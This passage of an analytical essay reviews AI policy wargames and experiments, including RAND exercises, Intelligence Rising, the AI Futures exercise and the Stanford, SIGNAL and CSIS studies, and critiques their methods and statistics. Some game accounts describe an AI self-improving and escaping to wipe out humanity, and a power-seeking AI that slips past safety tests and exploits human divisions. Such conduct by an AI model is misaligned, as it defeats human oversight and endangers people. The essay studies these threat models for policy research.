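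RAND also reports from these games that hostile messages succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages were convincing. This may be true, but the games are weak evidence for it, because the players were acting as policymakers and were only giving their opinions about the public.

### When an option is about to disappear

The Cyber Surprise game produced the most aggressive recommendations. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, describes six sessions held in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, US intelligence discovers that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can write software, analyse it and fix flaws in it. American spies are losing the access they have had to Chinese networks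 for years, because the flaws they relied on are being fixed at unprecedented speed.

Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a major typhoon, threatening the island's communications and chip production. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove its involvement. China may have ordered the attacks, LING MAO may be acting outside its operators' control, or somebody else may be exploiting the confusion.

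Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or to exploit the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it" and feared a lasting shift in the balance of power that could justify the risk of retaliation. There were six groups of perhaps a dozen people each, so "many" and "several" could cover a wide range of numbers.

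Use-it-or-lose-it reasoning is sometimes correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sabotaging LING MAO is worth 10 points more than doing nothing if the system would give China a decisive advantage. If it wouldn't, sabotage is worth 20 points less than doing nothing, because the United States has attacked China for no good reason. Waiting a week would settle the question, but the United States may have lost its access by then.

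If the advisers are 80 per cent sure that LING MAO is decisive, striking now is worth 4 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). Waiting is worth 8 points if the access is certain to last, because they would strike only if their fears proved correct. If the access has a 25 per cent chance of lasting, waiting is worth 2 points, so striking now is better. But if they are only 60 per cent sure, striking now is worth minus 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). Waiting is never worth less than zero, so it is then the better choice however soon the access will vanish.

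A deadline can justify acting early only if the action is worth taking on present evidence. Players in Cyber Surprise lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO's capabilities and didn't know how far comparable American models had come. Their fear of losing access may have made a strike seem better supported than it was.

The scenario's designers wrote the deadline into the briefing, so the players did not imagine it. Real officials might face such a deadline too, so it is useful to know that it pushes people towards sabotage, but the six sessions can't show how strongly. To measure that, RAND would have to run a version in which American access to Chinese networks stays secure, and count how many groups still recommend sabotage.

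Comparing Cyber Surprise with Robot Insurgency doesn't fill this gap. Both involve a cyberattack with several possible culprits, including China and an AI that nobody controls. Players in Robot Insurgency ended up wanting to cooperate with China, while many in Cyber Surprise wanted to attack a Chinese system. The difference may be due to the vanishing access, but it may also be because only one script eventually identified the culprit, or because different people were playing.

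### What players wished they had prepared

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they soon found that they didn't know how. Players doubted that the government could organise a wide shutdown, and asked which systems were riskiest and which infrastructure to disconnect first. With no better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Foreign companies may have made many of the robots, so American firms could not handle a shutdown alone.

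Some players proposed physical off switches, because an AI that has taken over a machine's software might ignore a shutdown command sent through that software. Two groups that worked backwards from the crisis raised concerns about security and civil rights. An off switch in every networked product would give considerable power to whoever controlled the switches, including a hacker.

Preparation was also the main concern in the ten games reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which involved 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus spreads around the world by accident while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether governments should restrict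 AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. But the capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful against a natural pandemic, so a government could invest in it without first settling either debate.

The economic games offered fewer measures of this kind. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games with players from government, business, civil society and think tanks in the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They expected income tax receipts to fall just as demand for public spending rose. They also worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist regulation, and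 they found no good way to slow the disruption at home without losing ground to China.

These warnings are forecasts by the players more than responses to a crisis. Nearly every group made the same forecast, which shows how common it is among such people, but the games didn't test whether it is correct. RAND's own recommendations include emergency spending that Congress approves in advance and that starts once job losses pass a set level, and trials of shorter working weeks and a universal basic income.

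European officials had more trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet whose government had publicly backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The government then lost the leverage it had in the first turn.

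Without an agreed threshold for declaring a national emergency, officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had a conflict of interest, because acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Players in Two Moonshots had a similar problem with the American company that claimed to have AGI. That company might exaggerate its system's abilities, while FlowGPT's developer might play down the risks, so a government laboratory able to test models would help in both cases.

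The European officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. They thought it was more useful to give specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk than to issue a general warning or say nothing. The European exercises seem calmer than Cyber Surprise, but the attackers in them were criminals and no rival state was about to gain a lasting advantage, so the difference doesn't show that Europeans are more cautious than Americans.

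### What the notes leave out

RAND's method is better suited to finding out what players discussed than how their opinions were split. Smith and colleagues often say whether a topic came up in one, two or all four of the Robot Insurgency runs, but they don't count how many players or groups chose each option. Their statement that players in all exercises considered cooperation with China vital is consistent with either unanimous agreement in every room or a few persuasive people in each room whom nobody contradicted.

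The report also doesn't say which runs produced which findings. The fourth run was made up of officials and the third mostly of analysts, so a breakdown by run might have shown whether officials were more or less willing than analysts to confront China before they knew who was responsible. The report has no transcripts from which readers could work this out, and no comparison group that faced the same attack with one feature changed.

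RAND intends to vary the scenario in future runs of Robot Insurgency. It may let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly, give them better-protected infrastructure, or hand them finished emergency plans to criticise. If players who can identify the culprit within hours still make the same recommendations as the first four groups, faster attribution matters less than those groups believed.

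How RAND combines its notes also affects what readers learn. In the economic games, notetakers filled in a standard template, an internal AI tool combined the findings, and RAND then reviewed them for accuracy and completeness. This is a sensible way to handle notes from 26 games, but a summary built around recurring themes tends to leave out points that only one group made, such as the warning about compromised telecommunications.

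An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology gives some outside support for RAND's findings. In *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then signs of foreign interference, and then indications that China might have achieved AGI. As in RAND's games, teams struggled to verify the intelligence, contain the threat and decide what response would be proportionate.

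In Robot Insurgency every player advised the American president, whereas some participants in this exercise represented China. Their moves might have shown whether the American teams judged Beijing correctly, but the institute's account leaves them out, along with the number of players and a tally of decisions. The agreement with RAND is only modest evidence, because both exercises drew on people already interested in AI and national security, and the institute presented its own research on AI risks to the participants just before they played.

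One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and RAND's players kept saying the same. But it seemed impossible to him to write a plan for every possible threat. If he is right, a general manual for AI crises would be of little use. Much of what RAND's players asked for was narrower, such as a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, which a government could draw up without knowing who or what will attack it.

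## How do players behave in a long race to build advanced AI?

In a Day After exercise, the president's advisers can recommend a deal with China without finding out whether China would keep it. A game about an AI race lasts for several turns, so players have time to sign a deal, cheat on it and get caught. Most of the evidence on how players behave in these games comes from Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total.

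### How the facilitators pooled their memories

Three of the game's designers, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, ran these games, sometimes jointly. After each game, they were meant to fill in a form, recounting the game from its early stages to its end and rating how prominent eleven themes had been, including agreements, espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. They completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

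Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, organised the rest of the study. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. The three facilitators then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers most need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept coming up, and how running the game had changed their own views. In a final session they put all the answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped similar ones and agreed on a label for each group.

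The three sensibly worked separately first, because otherwise two of them might have repeated whatever the first speaker remembered. But they had been swapping lessons from their games for years, as they acknowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. They had to rely mostly on memory for the 26 games without a form, and a nuclear strike is easier to remember than a treaty that held without incident. They also describe what they saw with words such as "generally" and "in most games", which could mean anywhere from 22 to 42 of the 43 games.

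A typical game had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. Of the 43 games, four were for AI companies, seven for think tanks or charities and seven for university courses. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

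If players who worry about AI risk neglect safety when they play a technology company, the finding is hard to interpret. A less worried executive might neglect safety even more, but the players may have been acting out what they already believed about technology companies.

### Racing, spying and promises of safety

The companies in Intelligence Rising usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Facilitators could see this because they knew how each team divided its researchers, even when the team hid that from the others. Teams also spied on one another and tended to form national blocs.

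TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, among them former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the facilitator, Gruetzemacher, told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, and no team had spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned the players that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time and that they might have a chance if they worked together, but they carried on racing. One team then deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity.

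The players chose to spend nothing on safety and to deploy the model after a clear warning. Those choices led to extinction because of the game's assumptions about how dangerous an unsafe model would be. TIME notes that the rules build in the belief of the game's makers that AI is imminent and probably dangerous. If the designers had assumed that an unsafe model would only crash a few websites, the same decisions could have led to a mild ending.

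Governments were slow in most games. Companies' products kept causing new problems, and by the time a government had dealt with one, the companies had moved on. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors say that even governments that tried to act early often did too little, and they compare this with the long delay before regulation made cars much safer. They also say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. The games could therefore show whether governments would take the initiative, which they mostly didn't, but not whether a more relaxed government could manage.

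Teams reached international agreements but often had trouble making them hold. Companies seldom chose to cooperate, and most cooperation was imposed from above. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI. The designers have become more worried about this over time, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. Gruetzemacher also told Axios that the race depends heavily on who holds power in the United States. A facilitator who decides the result of an imaginary election could therefore change how the game ends.

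Some of the study's main conclusions have little to do with how players behaved. One of the five insights the facilitators agreed on for decision-makers is that very few companies and states have the power to steer AI. They support this with real-world evidence, such as where top researchers prefer to work and who can afford enough chips. The argument may well be right, but the game had only four teams, so it could hardly have shown power spread among many.

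### How the rules reward a gamble

In one game of Intelligence Rising, for example, one person played China, one Tencent and one Alphabet, and two shared the United States. The American players spent six years of game time negotiating the "Singapore Agreement", under which each government would stop its own company from making AI more capable, while safety research would be open to everyone. Other companies, which the facilitator controlled, had not signed and kept working.

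Meanwhile, China's player had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn. An American player's first draft of the agreement committed China to a ban on hacking. China's player left that line out when he posted the amended draft, and the American signed it in a hurry without noticing. When China came close to winning through its cyber lead, the Americans told Alphabet they would let it break the agreement by developing cyber weapons. Alphabet's player tried to build AGI instead. He meant to do it secretly but misunderstood how secret moves worked, so everybody found out. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and China finished ahead.

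The players often explained their choices by the rules of the game, so this outcome may not be a warning about ambitious states and weak treaties. China's player chose cyber power because China started with five points of it, against four for the United States, and a big enough lead in any kind of power wins the game. He also expected the others to be kind people who cared about AI safety, and wanted to teach them a lesson about trusting ruthless partners. One of the Americans said afterwards that he had kept switching between imitating a real administration and playing an altruist who had got into government.

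*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce the game to players, explains how teams win and lose. A team wins if its military power, cyber power, soft power or budget stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops AGI or a set of specialised AI services that together are just as transformative. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops either technology without enough safety measures.

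Under these rules, a team that comes second does no better than a team that dies with everybody else. Suppose China will safely develop AGI next turn unless the United States deploys its own system now, and the American system has a 30 per cent chance of being safe. Waiting means certain defeat, so an American player who wants to win should deploy, despite a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe. But if a real president values an American victory at 100, a Chinese victory at 40 and a catastrophe at 0, deploying is worth 30 points to her on average and waiting is worth 40, so she should wait.

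The American player in the Singapore game noticed this problem during play. He could see that a Chinese victory was better than a disaster for everyone, but he thought acting on this would spoil a competitive game. He backed Alphabet's gamble on AGI and was unnerved by how easily he had done so. He asked for a version in which everyone could win together.

The rules also make it worthwhile to attack the leader. A team has to keep its three-point lead for a full turn, so its rivals know they have one turn left to reduce it. An attack can also lower the leader's chance of completing its research. Each die succeeds on a 5 or a 6, so if Alphabet needs one success, rolling four dice gives it an 80 per cent chance of getting AGI. China's attack left Alphabet with one die and a 33 per cent chance, and the roll failed. In reality, a company might have copies of its model in several countries, so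 bombing its headquarters might achieve much less.

The technology tree similarly affects how players think about time. It has four levels, with AGI at the top, and teams must assign all their AI researchers to some project every turn. Players may reach AGI sooner or later, but they can't discover that it was never reachable by this route, so fast AI progress in the game isn't evidence about real AI progress. Real leaders who doubt that AGI is coming can put off deciding what to do about it, but the tree removes that excuse for players.

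The broken agreement still has some value as evidence. Under pressure, China's player chose to drop the hacking clause, and Alphabet's player exploited a limited permission to do something far more dangerous. The rules didn't require either move, so somebody drafting a real treaty could learn from both. It is harder to learn from a game like this how often people would want to cheat if the rules didn't reward cheating.

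### After AGI, and before the first attack

Intelligence Rising ends when somebody builds AGI. Another game, RAND's Tsunami, covers what states do as they develop AGI and start to use it. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes it as a study of how national leaders decide to bring AGI into their societies while also dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. In a game that ends when AGI is invented, a government with a lead in AGI would win even if it couldn't use the system, for instance because its own civil service refused to work with it.

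RAND's second race game, Breakwater, is about attacks on a rival's AI programme. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. The game is exploratory, and RAND describes the findings from the early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses".

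In Two Moonshots, players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive measures, as Predd and colleagues found. In a longer race, the same belief can also affect the other side. If China's leaders think the United States expects AGI within a year, they may fear an American attack this year, even if they think AGI is ten years off. They might disperse their data centres or strike first. A game that gives each side its own estimate of when AGI will arrive, and lets each side guess the other's, could show whether people reason this way.

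Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the same rivalry mathematically, as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. Root can work out what each side should do, given what it values and expects. Breakwater can show whether players act differently, for example by misjudging what the other side values or refusing to order an attack that would be the best move in Root's model.

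American officials have played out the race too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process on AGI in 2022, with meetings in the White House Situation Room. Officials from several departments tried to anticipate American and Chinese actions, including by "playing them against each other". The details are classified, and Sullivan won't disclose how the exercises ended. The records would be some of the most valuable in the field, because the players held the kind of jobs that players in other games only pretend to have.

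### A pause that worked and one that didn't

The AI Futures exercise starts much later in the race, when superintelligence may be less than a year away. One participant played two variants that differed in which government wanted to stop.

In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, it was the Chinese government that was much more worried and competent than the players expect. It considered both an AI takeover and American dominance through AI unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

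The participant attributes this to the two governments' very different bargaining positions. If talks failed, the United States could expect to win the race, though with some risk that AI would take over. China therefore gained from almost any treaty that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed the treaty, it had little to offer the United States, which was content to keep racing. The United States also had more computing power and international influence. Even Brazil, an economic partner of China's, wouldn't support the proposal, because it was afraid of opposing the Americans.

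This is plausible, and more interesting than the outcomes themselves. The games test whether a government that wants a pause can get one. The organisers decided in advance which government would want one, so the results can't show how likely either is to do so. Whether China can get a pause may depend heavily on timing, since the second game began about nine months before superintelligence. Another participant thought China could have pushed for a deal harder and earlier, and wanted to play again to see whether it could win that way.

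Two games can't settle this, because the AI's goals are drawn at random in this exercise and the second group may have faced a more dangerous AI. That AI badly wanted power, although it had some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. It also exploited quarrels between the humans, who all relied on AI advisers by then. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive, and a person playing an AI does have an advantage, because the facilitator can rule that a speech has worked.

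Missile strikes also destroyed many data centres during the second game. This made Taiwan more important, because each month's production of new chips was now a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. Players worked this out themselves from the situation, without it being written into the scenario. A planner thinking about attacks on data centres could use the point even if the rest of the game was unrealistic.

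### The race takes over a game about chickens

Sentient Futures ran its adaptation of the AI Futures exercise to test whether the animal welfare movement's strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. The players met in Warsaw in September 2025. In their scenario, which began in January 2029, China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second of the four rounds, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

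Animal advocates ran large campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa, but they hardly affected consumers, who cared more about cheap and reliable food. When the European Union refused the chicken, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, but once the company had AGI it could replace them, and the American government ordered it to fire them. A pause in AI development collapsed soon after the parties agreed to it. By the last round, China was stockpiling food and a world war seemed close.

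Sentient Futures had earlier run the AI Futures exercise once without changes and once with an animal welfare scenario. All of these runs ended with the United States and China escalating. The organisers said that next time they would require more of the players' actions to be about animals instead of the AI race. Players who had built their careers around helping animals spent a surprisingly large part of a game about animals on the race. But the original exercise was built around that race, and the announcement of AGI halfway through would have drawn anyone's attention back to it. One player later complained that the animal groups had come without a prepared strategy, which may also explain why other roles set the agenda.

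The failure of the campaigns is weaker evidence than it seems, because no African consumers took part and someone in the game had to decide that low prices would sway them more than moral appeals. The collapse of the strike depended on fewer assumptions. Workers lose bargaining power when their employer can replace them, and a movement that relies on sympathetic employees can plan for this without accepting the rest of the scenario.

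### Which behaviours survive a change of rules

A behaviour that appears only in Intelligence Rising may well be caused by its rules, but if it also appears in games with other rules, the cause is more likely to be the players or the subject the games share.

| Behaviour in Intelligence Rising | What happened in the other race games | Rule that may encourage it | Change that would test this |
|---|---|---|---|
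| Racing to AGI | Continued in the animal-welfare game and the China-led AI Futures game; stopped in the US-led one | Only one team can win | Let all teams win together |
| Force against the leader | Missile strikes in one AI Futures game, preparations for war in the animal-welfare game | An attack removes dice from the leader's research | Let research survive an attack |
| Slow, reactive policy | Governments acted fast in the animal-welfare game | Two policy actions a turn | Allow more actions |
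| Companies neglecting safety | Companies ran safety tests in one AI Futures game, but missed the danger | Safety uses up scarce researchers | Give safety its own budget |

Racing and the use of force are the behaviours least likely to be products of one rulebook, because they appeared in games with different roles and different ways of deciding results. This is still far from independent confirmation, because the animal-welfare game derives from the AI Futures exercise, all of these games assume that the United States and China are rivals, and many of the players come from the same small community. The most useful exception is the US-led pause, in which a change in one government's attitude was enough to produce a peaceful ending. This suggests that the organisers' role sheets can affect the outcome more than any general tendency of players to race.

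The broken Singapore Agreement suggests that cooperating with China is much harder than recommending it, as players did in RAND's Robot Insurgency. But the threat also differed between the two games. Rogue AI had already attacked in Robot Insurgency, whereas players in a race are competing for a real prize while the danger is still hypothetical.

Slow policy is the finding that looks most like a product of the game's rules. The limit of two policy actions a turn may account for much of the slowness in Intelligence Rising. In the animal-welfare game, the American government banned meat grown from cells in the first round and later tightened controls on chip exports, and players noticed how quickly governments could overturn existing commitments. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because the governments in the animal-welfare game did not move quickly to make AI safe.

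The designers of Intelligence Rising already have some of what they need for a better comparison. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", based on research into how to govern advanced AI, to some games, which Gruetzemacher and his co-authors left out of their study. If governments that had the tree still acted late, a shortage of ideas probably didn't cause the earlier players' delay. However, groups weren't assigned to the two versions at random, so they may have differed in other ways.

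## Can a war game be run as a controlled experiment?

The designers of Intelligence Rising could have learned more from their policy tree by tossing a coin before each game to decide whether the players got it. Over many games, this would have spread civil servants, optimists and tired players roughly evenly between games with the tree and games without it, so the tree would have been the only systematic difference.

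Besides a coin toss, an experiment needs controls. As in any analytic game, the facilitators would have to keep everything else the same and run many games with the tree and many without it. They would also have to write down before the first game what counts as a government acting early, such as limiting dangerous research within three turns. If they decided this afterwards, they could search the records until they found a definition under which the two versions differed.

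*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) proposed combining war games with experimental methods, using cheap online games to collect many human decisions. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues later gave political scientists similar advice. They also warn, as Tecott notes, that making a game more immersive can make it harder to isolate the effect of a single factor.

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) adds that an experimental game should record decisions in a form that needs as little interpretation as possible. The game should also be neutral, offering players some moves that would support the hypothesis and some that would not. Organisers should talk to players as little as possible, in case they give away what they hope to see.

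### A model from nuclear strategy

Letchford and colleagues built SIGNAL, a game about nuclear-armed states, to meet these requirements. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used the online version in *Evidence of the unthinkable* to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or mainly disable electronics, make nuclear war more likely. Three players run the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange, and compete over five rounds to build infrastructure, gain resources and avoid losing territory. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, which were all high-yield in the 209 control games but included tailored ones in the 216 treatment games. Fixed rules decide every result, so no facilitator can favour one side, and the software logs every move.

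Their regression results imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games in both conditions. With 425 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 8 percentage points less nuclear use with tailored weapons to 9 points more. Tailored weapons could still have a small effect in this game, but a large one is unlikely.

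Even a carefully designed experiment can produce behaviour that results from the game's rules. SIGNAL players knew which round was the last, so they could launch a nuclear attack in it without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left the last round out of the count, the share of control games with nuclear use fell from 73 to 61 per cent, which means that players in about one control game in eight used nuclear weapons only in the last round.

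Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, using the same treatment and scenarios similar to the game's. About 33 per cent of respondents with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use, against 64 per cent of those who also had tailored weapons. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. But respondents could tick several options, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to tick. When only each person's top recommendation was counted, the shares were about 9 and 15 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant.

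SIGNAL got so many players by giving up much of what attracts people to war games. Many of the players came from a university laboratory or from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and they competed for points in a fictional country. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that the game lacks the immersion of a tactical war game and the professional policymakers of a seminar game.

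### The Stanford game about an AI weapon

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues at Stanford (2024) ran an experiment with experts instead. They recruited 107 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia, and organised them into 21 teams. Language models later played the same game for comparison, but the human results are interesting on their own.

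In the scenario, set in 2026, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts are near the Taiwan Strait, surrounded by small boats of China's maritime militia, which have fired on an American helicopter. The crews are overworked, and defences operated by people can't respond fast enough to so many threats. The players are deputies to the heads of the main security departments, along with senior officers, and they advise the president on what to do over the next week. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis with China.

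In the first move, each team recommends when American forces may open fire and how they should use a new AI weapon. The team can let the weapon fire automatically, use it only to pick targets, or leave it off. The researchers told randomly chosen teams that the weapon was highly accurate and the rest that it was less accurate. They also randomly varied whether the crew had high or low training with it.

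In the second move, the teams learn that the president let the weapon fire automatically and that it killed members of the Chinese militia. China then either escalates or tries to preserve the status quo, again at random. The teams pick their response from a list that includes diplomacy, economic measures, cyber operations and invasion. There were 21 possible actions over the two moves, so the researchers could record each team's decisions as a yes or no for each action, without interpreting a conversation.

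The president uses the weapon whatever the team advised, as Lamparth and colleagues explain in the published version. All the teams therefore start the second move in the same position, so their responses can be compared. But a team that wanted the weapon switched off must deal with deaths it tried to prevent, and the game can't show whether cautious advice leads to a calmer crisis.

Two levels of weapon accuracy, two of crew training and two Chinese postures make eight combinations, with only two or three teams in each. Researchers can still use all 21 teams to estimate the effect of each treatment. For example, they can compare all the teams that had an accurate weapon with all those that didn't, whatever their crews' training. They are much less likely to find out whether training matters more when the weapon is inaccurate, because that means comparing groups of about five teams.

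China's posture had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended, but the crew's training did not. Accuracy seemed to make some difference, though not a statistically significant one.

As expected of security experts, the players gave different advice against an escalating China than against a restrained one. The result is still useful because it suggests that they paid attention to the briefing and that the game could detect a large effect. The result for accuracy matters more for AI policy, because it would be alarming if officials were as willing to hand control to an unreliable weapon as to a reliable one. In their summary of results, Lamparth and colleagues label the human response to accuracy "No Effect", with a note that they saw a tendency. A reader who misses the note could easily draw the alarming conclusion, which the experiment was far too small to support.

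### What 21 teams can detect

Suppose ten teams hear that the weapon is accurate and eleven hear that it isn't, and that teams choose automatic fire about half the time. Even if accuracy makes no difference, the two groups will rarely choose it at exactly the same rate. The typical size of the chance difference, called the standard error, is

√(0.25/10 + 0.25/11) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points.

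By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 43 percentage points. A true difference of 43 points would reach that level only half the time, because chance lowers the observed difference as often as it raises it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 61 points, so accuracy would have to raise the share of teams choosing automatic fire from about 20 to about 80 per cent.

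Few things change experts' advice that much. If accuracy raised the share by 20 percentage points, the effect would still matter a great deal to a navy, but an experiment of this size would detect it only about 15 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 98 teams in each group, or nearly 1,000 experts in total at five players a team.

A null result from 21 teams is therefore not evidence that accuracy has no effect. Even if both groups had chosen automatic fire at the same rate, a true difference of up to 43 percentage points in either direction would fit the data. SIGNAL's null result is much more informative because it ruled out differences of more than about 9 points. Small samples also make significant results less trustworthy, because only large observed differences can reach statistical significance. The effect of China's posture is probably real,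 but any estimate of its size from this game is likely too high.

These calculations use 21 teams instead of 107 people because each team discusses the crisis and makes one recommendation. If a retired admiral talks her four teammates into automatic fire, the researchers have observed one decision, not five. The researchers also assigned the treatments to whole teams. Statisticians adjust for similarity within teams by dividing the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the team size and ρ measures how alike teammates' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). With five players per team and a ρ of 0.5, 107 people provide about as much information as 36 independent people. When a team gives a single answer, ρ is 1, and the number falls to 21.

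Ignoring the correction would treat the 107 people as independent and make the experiment look much stronger than it is. A true difference of 27 points would seem to be enough, when 61 are needed.

The same problem seems to appear in a small part of the SIGNAL study. Reddie and Goldblum analysed nuclear use once by game and once by nuclear-armed player, with two such players in each game. The estimated effect was identical to three decimal places, but its standard error fell from 0.218 to 0.154, exactly as it would if they had entered each game's outcome twice. Neither estimate was significant, so their conclusion stands, but double counting could have made a borderline result falsely significant.

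### Does it matter if a rival's AI is a mystery?

*Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes another attempt at an experiment. In early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security took part in two tabletop exercises. They advised Green State, whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave them identical briefings except for one intelligence estimate. Only one group knew how much AI Purple used in its armed forces and government. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated from a crisis to limited strikes, and then to strikes on military bases and infrastructure across the region.

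In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, military and other measures, or in how forceful those measures were. Later they also gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk and chose similar parts of Purple's military network to attack. The only significant difference came in the last round, when players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes and players who didn't know about it favoured a more aggressive conventional response. The second group argued that they should "escalate to de-escalate", making up for what they didn't know with a show of force.

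Both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in how much they knew about that AI, so the experiment could not show whether AI itself makes a crisis worse. CSIS presents the similarities between the groups as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but testing that view would require a group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS suggests for future research. The sample was also too small to establish that the groups were alike. Even if all 29 players had decided independently, the true difference between the groups would have had to be about 52 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

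The players weren't independent, because each group discussed the crisis in its own room. If both exercises used two rooms, there were only four discussions. One persuasive player arguing for escalation in one of them could have produced much of the difference in the last round. CSIS also made at least six comparisons between the groups. If six independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 per cent. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people respond more forcefully to a rival whose AI they don't understand, though the idea is plausible and deserves a larger experiment.

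### Nine thousand people and no conversation

Researchers can get much larger samples by studying one person at a time. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It studied **automation bias**, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its quality deserves. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had ten seconds or less to decide whether each plane belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized who gave the advice, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

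In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised this by only 1.7 percentage points, but the sample was large enough to detect the difference. The Stanford game also varied how reliable the AI was supposed to be, but its team would have needed an effect more than 30 times as large to detect it.

Their best-known result is that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from an AI. The chance was 25 per cent for this group, 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This may be right, but they measured people's backgrounds instead of assigning them at random, so other differences between these people may explain the pattern, however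 large the sample. Changing an answer also isn't always a mistake, because the advice was often correct.

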